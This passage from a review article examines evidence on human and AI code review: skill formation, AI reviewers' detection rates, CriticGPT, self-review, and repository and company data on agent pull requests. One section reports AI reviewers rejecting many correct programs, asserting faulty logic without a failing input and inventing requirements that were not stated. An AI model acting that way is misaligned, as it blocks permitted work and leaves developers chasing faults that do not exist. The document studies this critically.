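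This result depends less on model quality than the others do, although GPT-4o is an old model by now. The assistant could already solve both tasks, so a better one would not have given participants better code to learn from, and might have left them with even fewer errors to fix. Shen and Tamkin didn't test coding agents, but they expect a larger loss of understanding with them because an agent requires less participation than a chat assistant, where composing a question at least makes people think about the problem. An agent could have the opposite effect on someone who used the time it saved to ask about the code, as the two highest scorers did.

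### Skills people never learned and skills they lose

The quiz measured how much participants had learned about Trio, a library none of them knew beforehand. The group with AI assistance learned less about it in an hour than the other group did. People often cite the quiz as evidence that AI makes programmers forget how to program, but it didn't test whether they lost skills they already had.

A programmer loses a skill when they could once do something unaided and no longer can. Someone who wrote the library's billing code by hand for ten years and then let agents write it for two may still understand fees perfectly well, or may have become slow to notice a wrong date calculation. To find out, researchers would have to test programmers without AI, have some work with agents for months while others worked without them, and then test everyone again. METR's difficulties suggest that few programmers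 would now agree to join the group without agents. Even in Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs, which lasted about an hour, between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

Research in other fields is also mostly about learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with a GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later unaided exam. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could ask an AI for help. Average performance improved in every group. It improved least where help was easy to get, though the statistical support for that difference is weak.

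*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with AI use, but its tests do not show that AI caused the change. It relies on Shen and Tamkin for causal evidence. A lot of argument about programmers' skills therefore rests on one experiment with 52 people, who took a quiz minutes after the task.

The evidence that programmers are actually losing skills is mostly testimony. Some of the employees Anthropic asked about their work worried that the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code were wasting away, although others said Claude let them work competently in areas they would once have avoided. Bainbridge's argument about plant operators gives a reason to take the worry seriously. But people can be wrong in either direction about whether they have become worse at finding faults. One developer in METR's second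 experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests a reluctance to work without AI but not necessarily a loss of the ability to do so.

The difference affects what a team should do. Someone who never learned a library can't review code that uses it, however good their other skills are, but the team can have them learn it before they approve such code. If experienced programmers are losing the ability to find faults, they would need regular practice at work that agents could do faster, and the team would have to decide whether that practice is worth the time without knowing how quickly the ability fades.

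## Experiments in which AI helps the reviewer

If people miss many of the faults in code, a team can add an AI reviewer, a language model that comments on or judges a proposed change. It can read every line of every pull request without getting tired. But it also misses some faults and reports others that don't exist, and a person who trusts it may stop looking for the faults it missed. The benefit therefore depends partly on whether the person and the model tend to miss the same faults.

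### How two checks combine

Suppose that 100 defective changes arrive, the model misses 30 percent of them, and the person misses 40 percent. If the two checks are independent, the person misses 40 percent of the 30 that got past the model, so 12 slip through. If the person finds only 20 percent of what the model missed, 24 slip through:

```
share that slips through = share the model misses × share of those the person also misses

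independent checks:   0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12
dependent checks:     0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24
```

The person in the second case isn't necessarily a worse reviewer. Someone who catches 6 of the 30 faults that the model missed, and 54 of the 70 that it caught, still has a detection rate of 60 percent. But the 54 add nothing, because the model had already reported them. With the same two detection rates, anywhere from 0 to 30 faults could slip through, depending on how much the misses overlap. (All this assumes that the person acts on everything the model correctly reports.)

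The human reviewer and the model miss the same faults when those faults are hard for anyone to see, or when the model's comments draw the person's attention away from the rest of the code. When the same model writes and reviews a change, it may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

### Faults that people and models both miss

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how well current AI reviewers find real bugs. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that had been confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, while the other half got past review and were reported later. Each AI reviewer received the change, its description and the project as it stood at the time, but no hint that there was a bug. Three language models then judged whether any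 of the reviewer's comments identified the known bug.

The best AI reviewer was Claude Opus 5, running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. (Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.) Claude identified the bug in its five top-ranked comments in 71.9 percent of cases. It found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2 percent of those they had missed. Reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes on average.

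These figures give a rough measure of how much people and the model tend to miss the same bugs. The model missed about 281 of the 1,000 bugs. Human reviewers had caught about 102 of those, or 36 percent, compared with half of all the bugs. Together, people and the model found 82.1 percent of the bugs and missed 17.9 percent, whereas they would have missed about 14 percent if the two checks had been independent. The extra overlap is fairly small, and adding either check to the other clearly helps.

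The human detection rate is 50 percent because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which makes human reviewers look better than they are. The changes date back as far as 2015, so their reviewers presumably seldom had an AI review to read. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a person reads the model's comments first.

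AI reviewers are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7 percent of the bugs, and Opus 5, released about five months later, found 71.9 percent. Part of that gain comes from Opus 5 making more comments, about six per change compared with about two for Opus 4.6. When only the top-ranked comment is counted, the share of bugs found rose from 36 to 42 percent. The benchmark doesn't score false alarms, so it can't show whether the extra comments were worth reading.

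The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and bug fixes. According to Yang and colleagues' statistical model, an AI reviewer with a 70 percent chance of catching a bug in a new feature would have about a 55 percent chance in an otherwise similar bug fix. Perhaps the reviewer checks mainly whether the fix works and misses what else it breaks. Bugs visible in the changed lines were much easier to find than bugs that required looking at other files, knowing the project or running the program. A reviewer with a 60 percent chance of catching one of these harder bugs would have about an 80 percent chance of catching a visible one.

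On 800 further tasks from two private codebases at a large company, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs in these codebases were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects, but this difference explained just a fifth of the performance gap. The models may also have seen the public projects' later fixes during training, which would make the public scores too high.

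The AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They mostly read code and ran it in only about 8 percent of their steps. In one change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers automatically, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Kaufman and colleagues found people making the same mistake with incomplete comments. If the library's pull request says that the change works "as the lending desk asked", a reviewer, whether a person or a model, might not think to ask the lending desk.

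Human reviewers were better than the AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems, but worse at catching severe bugs and threats to reliability. Yang and colleagues conclude that teams could leave small, low-stakes changes to AI reviewers alone, but that a person should make the final decision on important ones.

### When the person reads the model's review first

OpenAI studied people and models reviewing code together in 2024, when the code was usually a short answer in a chat. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also rated critiques of the altered code, and the training rewarded CriticGPT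 for writing the kind of critique they rated highly.

One example used the `/safedir` task from the security experiment by Perry and colleagues. ChatGPT's code checked only whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, and CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass. For example, `/safedir-old` would pass.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the Python library involved.

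In the human-AI teams, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. They often deleted comments but added them less often. The teams' reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own reviews, but they contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints. The contractors mostly filtered out the model's false alarms and did little to find what it had missed. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*, raters preferred the teams' reviews to those of unaided people more than 60 percent of the time.

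CriticGPT also changed how people judged work that had already passed a check. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, only 6 percent got a similarly poor rating. The critiques may have pointed out real problems, but they may also have led some contractors to see problems that weren't there.

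Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran an experiment closer to ordinary code review. They had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, do 72 reviews of Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted one to seven issues in each program, mostly maintainability problems and some functional bugs. The developers did a third of the reviews unaided, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves, had GPT-4 rephrase them, and told participants that they were automatic.

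Developers kept an average of 89 percent of the issues GPT-4 raised. (This is presumably an average of each review's percentage, since they kept 7.1 of 8.8 issues per review, or nearer 81 percent overall.) Their final reviews were longer and reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 in the unaided reviews. But the typical review found half of the planted issues with or without GPT-4's help. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues and 1.6 for the other issues GPT-4 raised.

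GPT-4's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept those and searched the rest of the code as well as they did unaided, they would have found about 71 percent. They found about 50 percent, which suggests they caught only about one in seven of the issues GPT-4 had missed. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it is even lower than the one in five in the dependent example above.

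The likely reason is that GPT-4's review steered developers' attention. Those who started from it mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to. Developers working unaided varied much more in which lines they chose. Across all the programs, their comments covered 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from the review.

The experiment had only 24 reviews per condition, so it could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm. If unaided developers find 50 percent of the planted issues, the results are compatible with developers who had GPT-4's help finding between about 33 and 66 percent. GPT-4 is also much weaker than current models. Developers who received the complete list kept nearly all of it and so typically reported every planted issue. If an AI reviewer finds almost everything, following it closely does little harm, but the human check also adds little.

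The AI reviews saved no time. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without help and 56 minutes with help from GPT-4, though the difference was not statistically significant. Developers had to read the comments and check them against the code, which took time even when every comment was right.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the AI review only after they have finished their own. This would keep the person's search independent, but it wouldn't save time. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using AI in review at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two pull requests, one with an AI summary and list of concerns at the start, and the other with an assistant that answered only when asked, which was designed partly to avoid steering reviewers' attention. Participants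 generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, where they are probably least able to notice what the AI missed. The study didn't measure how many bugs they found.

Reading other comments first can help reviewers. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without seeing existing comments. Those who saw comments found specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment about one missing check may prompt a reviewer to look for others like it.

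### Explanations and agreement

Showing reviewers a model's reasons might help if they follow it too readily. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explanations in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. They recruited 34 people online, about half of them working developers. Each participant decided whether to accept or reject each of nine real pull requests with fewer than 55 changed lines, and GPT-4o recommended a decision on each one. Participants saw only the recommendation for three of the pull requests. For another three, they also saw a list of comments giving reasons. For the remaining three, they saw the comments plus detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

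| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Average trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.41 |
| Recommendation and comments | 89% | 3.77 |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 77% | 3.99 |

Adding comments significantly increased agreement, and the full set of explanations significantly increased trust compared with the bare recommendation. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail makes a recommendation more credible but also gives people more to object to. One participant found the model's argument plausible, noticed that its recommendation contradicted the argument, and rejected the recommendation. But the differences between the two versions that gave reasons were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so their suggestion is a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

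The experiment can't show whether explanations lead people to accept bad changes on bad advice, because GPT-4o's recommendation always matched what the project had decided, so more agreement meant more right answers by the researchers' standard. The people who followed the AI 89 percent of the time might have followed wrong advice just as often, or they might have noticed flaws in its reasoning. To find out, Gao and colleagues propose varying both the amount of explanation and whether the recommendation is correct.

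A flaw in how their software assigned pull requests to conditions also made some appear under one condition more often than they should have. This may account for part of the differences.

### Objections to correct code

AI reviewers also reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 small tasks and asked whether each program met its written requirement. The models could not run any code. They answered in three ways: with a verdict alone, with a verdict and an explanation, and with a verdict, an explanation and, if they rejected the program, a corrected version. The table shows results for three of the models on HumanEval, a standard collection of short Python tasks.

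| Model | Answer requested | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict | 26% | 2% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 59% | 0% |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 73% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Verdict | 26% | 2% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 34% | 1% |
| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 36% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict | 26% | 9% |
| | Verdict and explanation | 23% | 7% |
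| | Verdict, explanation and fix | 34% | 5% |

People often ask a model for more explanation to make it more careful. Here, this often made the model stricter, so it accepted fewer buggy programs but rejected far more correct ones. On another collection, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected up to 62 percent of the correct programs and GPT-4o up to 88 percent.

In nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections, the model claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14 percent, it invented a requirement. Some of these objections may be more reasonable than the scores suggest, because a short description, like the library's request, can fail to say what the program should do in some cases. But a reviewer who sees a confident explanation and a suggested fix still has to work out whether anything was wrong.

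False rejections can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are defective and that GPT-4o performs as it did on HumanEval. When it gives only a verdict, it would correctly reject about 49 changes and wrongly reject about 249. When it also gives an explanation, it would correctly reject all 50 and wrongly reject about 556, so eleven out of twelve rejections would be wrong. People soon ignore a system that is wrong this often, as Parasuraman and Riley observed of other alarms.

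These models are older than the ones Yang and colleagues tested, and an AI reviewer that can run code can test for the bugs it reports. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's corrected version on tests before accepting the model's objection. A team can get some of the same benefit by asking the AI reviewer for an input that makes the code fail, which a person can try in a minute.

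OpenAI deals with false alarms by having its AI reviewer comment less. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that automatically checks every pull request at the company. It can search the whole codebase and run code, which both increased the number of serious faults it caught and reduced false alarms. They wanted each comment to be worth more than it costs:

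```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
        - cost of checking the comment
        - P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

As an invented example, suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and the lost patience from a false alarm counts as another five minutes. A comment with a 50 percent chance of being right then saves a net 17.5 minutes on average. One with a 20 percent chance loses 2 minutes on average, so the AI reviewer should not post it. But one in five of those withheld comments would have identified a real fault. A change that gets no comments may therefore still have faults that the model identified as possible but did not report, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

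Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. This figure doesn't measure how many comments were correct, since programmers can ignore a good comment or follow a bad one. They also often used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to make the change.

### Models that review their own code

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code, as Codex, and to review it. When Codex had written the whole pull request, 46 percent of the reviewer's comments led to a change, compared with 53 percent when a person had written it. In a separate test on known issues, the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the issues in Codex's code than in human code. With less computing time, its performance also dropped faster on Codex's code.

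Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both kinds of code. The figures are also consistent with a model being somewhat worse at finding its own mistakes. But they could also arise because Codex's remaining faults are harder to find, or because people are less inclined to revise code they didn't write. The known issues in the test came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people had then confirmed. The test therefore left out faults that these models never notice, which matter most when the same model writes and reviews the code.

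Blain and Noiseux tested self-review more directly. They took 89 programs in which their solver had proved a security flaw, gave each back to the model that had written it, and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (79 percent) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19, and GPT-4o 12 of 18. So a model can often find a flaw it has just written, and self-review is much better than no review.

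However, the 79 percent probably overstates the detection rate, because the request told the models to look for security problems and every program had one. Without any secure programs, the experiment also can't show how often the models would have raised a false alarm. No other model reviewed the same code, so we don't know whether the 19 misses were specific to these models or were flaws that any model would have missed.

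There is little evidence so far that having a second company's model review the code overcomes shared blind spots. Yang and colleagues had an agent merge several independent reviews of each change into one. A single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 57 percent of the bugs in its top five comments. Merging three reviews by that model raised this to 61 percent, and merging reviews by three different models, one of them from Anthropic, did no better, at 60 percent. The merging step may have discarded some good comments, and most of the benchmark's code predates coding agents, so a different model might still be more useful for reviewing code that an agent wrote.

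## What repositories and company records show about review in practice

Participants in an experiment look at the code because researchers asked them to, but a busy person at work can approve a change without opening it. GitHub and similar systems log who commented on each pull request, who approved it and when, so researchers can look for signs of how often and how closely people check agents' code.

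### Pull requests with no recorded review

Many of these studies use AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests, each labeled as written by an agent or a person. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of the agent-written pull requests, all from repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks). They found no recorded review for 61 percent.

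That sounds like widespread neglect, but the figure has no human comparison. Duma and colleagues therefore also looked only at repositories where they had pull requests by both agents and people:

| Who left review comments | Agent PRs, all repositories | Agent PRs, shared repositories | Human PRs, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
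| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Number of PRs | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

In the shared repositories, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to get a review. A person took part in 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the people's. The 61 percent comes mostly from the other repositories, where 74 percent of agent pull requests had no recorded review. Some of those repositories may be projects that one person runs with an agent, with nobody else to comment.

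The kind of review differed more than the amount. Among pull requests with a review, people were the only reviewers for 8 percent of those by agents and 25 percent of those by people. (The paper's text also gives the mixed share for all reviewed agent pull requests as 40 percent, but the counts in its table make it 31.)

About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with less than 2 percent on human pull requests. People took part equally often in both kinds of pull request, but they wrote less about the code when an agent had submitted it. Excluding instructions to agents and commands to other automatic tools, those who took part left about 1.4 comments per agent pull request and 2.4 per human one.

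None of this shows how many changes people read. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read it carefully, found nothing wrong and merged it. Good code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The developer who ran the agent may also have read the code and asked for corrections before opening the pull request, in a conversation that GitHub doesn't record.

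The opposite error is also possible, because the researchers' category for human review includes comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which people can write without reading the code. The researchers first tried to separate these remarks from comments on the code, but the boundary was too unstable.

### What happens after a comment

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. AI reviewers started 56 percent of the conversations, and people started the rest. Only 6,519 of those started by people were about code that an agent had submitted under its own account.

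Conversations that people started were 11.8 percent longer when an agent had written the code (roughly 2.0 comments instead of 1.8). Longer conversations do not necessarily mean closer scrutiny. In one exchange of 16 comments, the reviewer spent much of the conversation finding out what the agent could do. The agent offered to move some of its changes to a separate pull request, then said it could not create one.

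Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6 percent of conversations about human code led to a related change without further exchanges between people and AI, compared with 17.5 percent for agent code. These figures overstate the difference in how often comments led to changes, because nearly all conversations about human code ended at that first stage, while two thirds of those about agent code continued with a reply from an agent. Of the agent-code conversations that did end there, about half led to a change, which is close to the figure for human code. The rates were lower at later stages, so agents may still be worse at acting on comments.

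People asked for clarification, for example about why the author had removed something, in 31 percent of their opening comments on human code and 17 percent of those on agent code. On agent code, they more often proposed a change without asking a question or explaining what was wrong.

Reviewers may have asked fewer questions because they saw little point in asking an agent about its intentions, or because agents' descriptions answer more questions in advance. In an earlier sample of pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, the median description was 355 words, compared with 56 for human pull requests. Either way, reviewers made less use of questions, which are one way they come to understand a change.

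Authors adopted 56.5 percent of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6 percent of those from AI reviewers. But AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so authors adopted almost the same number from each, roughly 14,500 from people and 14,600 from AI. Authors also had to ignore or reject some 73,000 other AI suggestions.

Some of the rejected AI suggestions were still useful. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 that had received a reply. The suggested code was wrong in 29 percent of them, but in 24 percent the author fixed the problem in a different way. Those fixes count as failures in an adoption rate, even though the AI reviewer had pointed out something worth changing.

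### What a merge shows

The sample with the long descriptions comes from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025). In it, Watanabe, Li and colleagues matched 567 pull requests from early 2025 whose descriptions named Claude Code as the source with 567 human pull requests by the same people in the same repositories. The design is strong because a maintainer's opinion of the submitter should affect both groups about equally.

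Maintainers merged 83.8 percent of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0 percent of the human ones. Among the merged pull requests, 54.9 percent of those from Claude Code and 58.5 percent of the human ones were not revised before merging. The median time to merge was a little over an hour in both groups.

The gap in merge rates is real, but it is weak evidence about errors. Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 59 of the 92 rejections of Claude Code's pull requests. In 11 cases the project had chosen another solution, and in 5 the pull request existed only to trigger automatic checks. Only one rejection was explicitly for broken functionality. The human and Claude Code pull requests also contained different kinds of work. Claude Code's more often added tests or reorganised code, and 40 percent had more than one purpose, compared with 12 percent of the human ones.

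The time to merge is equally hard to interpret. The typical Claude Code pull request added 48 lines, which someone reading 400 lines an hour would finish in about seven minutes. An hour between opening and merging is enough time for a careful reading, but the maintainer may not have spent any of it reviewing the code.

### Why the studies disagree

According to Agarwal and colleagues, studies of agent pull requests report opposite results on basic questions, such as whether agents' changes are larger than people's and whether maintainers accept them more readily. Many of these studies use the same dataset, AIDev, so differences in raw data can't fully explain the conflicting results.

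Part of the answer is that "agents" covers several products that people use in different ways. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, took closed agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. They also inspected 364 merged ones by hand, looking for cases where a reviewer had asked for revisions or added corrections:

| Agent | Share merged | Merged PRs inspected | Of these, with revisions or corrections from review |
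|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 71% | 167 | 1 |
| Cursor | 71% | 33 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 61% | 8 | 0 |
| Copilot | 59% | 49 | 29 |
| Devin | 54% | 107 | 25 |

If maintainers merged 65 percent of human pull requests, a researcher who sampled mostly Codex pull requests would report that maintainers prefer agents' work, and one who sampled mostly Devin pull requests would report that they prefer humans' work. The table doesn't show that Codex writes better code. Peralta and colleagues think the agents' results differ partly because people use them in different projects, some of which have much stricter rules than others.

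The choice of repositories can change the merge rate even for one agent. Claude Code's merge rate is 61 percent here but was 84 percent in the sample by Watanabe and colleagues. They accepted repositories with as few as 10 stars and kept only pull requests from people who had also submitted comparable work without the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Bhavnagri that found that more popular repositories merge agents' pull requests less often. A bad change probably does more harm in a project with many users, and such a project attracts more contributions from strangers.

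How a study defines human review matters at least as much. Peralta and colleagues describe 89 percent of their closed pull requests as human-reviewed, whereas Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 16 percent of theirs. The repositories differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Peralta and colleagues meant to exclude pull requests without human comments, yet a third of the rejected ones they inspected had neither a comment nor a failed check to explain the decision. Their filter seems to have removed pull requests that had only bot comments but kept many that had no comments at all.

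Filters also cannot settle whether the developer who invoked an agent counts as an independent reviewer. If a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result carefully and merges it, the change has had independent review if the agent is considered the author, but not if the developer is. In their own sample, Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, while 21.5 percent of human pull requests had no reviewer besides their author. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on how one counts that developer.

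The developer should count as a reviewer when the question is whether a person can verify code, but not when it is whether a second person would notice a misunderstanding, as the library's reviewer did.

A few very active contributors can also skew an average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. The review rate for pull requests without signs of AI use stayed at about 80 percent from early 2024 to mid-2026. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave equal weight to each contributor instead of each pull request. Among "fleet operators", who merge hundreds of pull requests in a quarter, the rate fell below 30 percent.

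For example, suppose nine developers each submit 10 agent pull requests, and colleagues review 80 percent of them. A tenth developer submits 300, and colleagues review 30 percent. The review rate is 42 percent across all pull requests, while the average of the ten developers' rates is 75 percent. The average better describes the team's habits, but the overall rate is what matters for the software, because any change could contain a fault.

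Reviewers at the same organisations also wrote fewer comments. By June 2026, comments per pull request had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for those without. The two declines were similar, so reviewers were probably not reacting only to AI authorship. They may have had less time for everything, or authors may have used AI to fix small problems before review.

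Most of these records describe a practice that was changing quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that merged agent changes without human review became much rarer between mid-2025 and early 2026, so the 61 percent from AIDev, whose first version appeared in 2025, is probably not the current rate.

### Where the work piles up in companies

Company records can be used to follow a change from the first line of code to the finished feature. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. They compared firms before and after the adoption of coding agents, and used firms that adopted later or not at all to estimate what would have happened without the agents. Lasting differences between firms therefore can't explain the results. The results could still be skewed if firms adopted agents just as they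 were about to grow for other reasons, although Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks and legal approval took.

In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, agents led to 30 percent more lines of code and 23 percent more pull requests. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Chen and Stratton also estimated how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain. They place the bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions.

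Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that, in the updated data, pull requests rose by 35.7 percent after firms adopted agents, and finished tasks rose by 13.7 percent, which was borderline statistically significant. The time from submission to approval grew by 56.1 percent. Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review took 58.5 percent longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6 percent.

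Woodruff, who writes about keeping software simple, had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to the growing volume of code by approving it unread, but withdrew the claim after seeing these figures. That was reasonable, at least for the typical firm in this sample, because if reviewers were mostly approving changes unread, approvals should have become faster and comments rarer.

But it is less clear that people were "reading harder", as Woodruff puts it. Such logs record when a review began and ended, so a longer review may include days when the reviewer was busy with something else or the author was making corrections. The rise in comments and revisions is better evidence of attention, but it may also mean that the code was worse when submitted and reviewers worked harder to reach the same standard.

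The extra comments at these firms contrast with the fall in comments at the AI developers. Firms that pay to monitor their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and AI developers may have handed more of their work to agents. Some of the extra comments may come from machines, since 79.1 percent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, although people still wrote most of the reviews. Together, the results suggest that the effect of adopting agents on review varies between companies.

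Code volume grew more at Meta. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that over one year, the number of lines in the average change by a human author grew by 105.9 percent, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51 percent. They attribute more than 80 percent of that growth to agents. Multiplying the two increases suggests that each developer submitted about three times as much code as a year before. After the same increase, the reviewer in the earlier calculation, who had time to read 32 percent of a team's output, could read about 10 percent.

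Meta's engineers fell behind on reviews. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours dropped, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. These are year-to-year comparisons at one company, without the comparison group that Chen and Stratton had. Adding AI reviewers may not clear such a backlog, since people who used AI for review in the survey by Newman and colleagues did not report less trouble with volume.

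Companies that sell tools for dealing with these problems publish more alarming numbers. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports that output is rising while quality declines and incidents increase. Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about AI's effect on their teams. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites CircleCI data on 28 million automated runs, in which activity on unfinished work surged while the flow of changes into the main version of the code stayed flat or declined. CircleCI sells a service for building and testing code, so it would profit if companies decided that their problem lies in those steps.

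CircleCI has a commercial interest, but its numbers fit those of Chen and Stratton fairly well. The claim about incidents needs more caution because Chen and Stratton's data do not cover outages. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, but a company can have more outages without more bug reports.

### Does closer review lead to fewer defects?

Several studies from before coding agents linked review to what happened after release, and Farrag summarises two of them. In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues found that low review coverage was associated with more defects after release. In 2016, Thongtanunam and colleagues found that parts of a program also tended to have more defects after release when their reviewers had little expertise in them. The second result is relevant to agents because agents let people submit and approve changes to code they don't know.

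Neither study can prove that review prevented defects. Teams may skip review when they are rushed, and rushed teams also write worse code. Experts may avoid badly designed parts of a program, which would have more defects no matter who reviewed them.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because teams review the changes they consider riskiest most closely. Meta's records contain an extreme example. In 2022 Meta wrote that its engineers had to review every change "without exception". By 2026 it had a system called RADAR that could accept some changes with no human review. Changes that RADAR reviewed were later reversed at one third the rate of other changes, and they caused incidents in live products at one fiftieth the rate.

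Selection presumably explains this result, so it isn't evidence that human review causes incidents. RADAR first excludes sensitive kinds of code. A statistical model then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident, and only changes below a set level of risk continue. The default limit for ordinary changes by people is the safest 5 percent, while the limit for some trusted automatic sources may be the safest half. Finally, a language model reads the change and must classify it, with high confidence, as containing only safe kinds of edit.

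This kind of selection can produce very large differences. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Even before any review, the flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest (60/10 divided by 40/90). Comparing only the safest changes with all the others would give an even wider gap.

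The one-fiftieth figure shows that Meta can identify changes that seldom cause trouble, which is useful, but not whether human reviewers would have prevented some of the incidents that did occur. A footnote in the paper seems to say that experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though its wording is unclear. The paper gives neither the number of incidents nor the experts' reasons, and everyone involved knew how each case had turned out.

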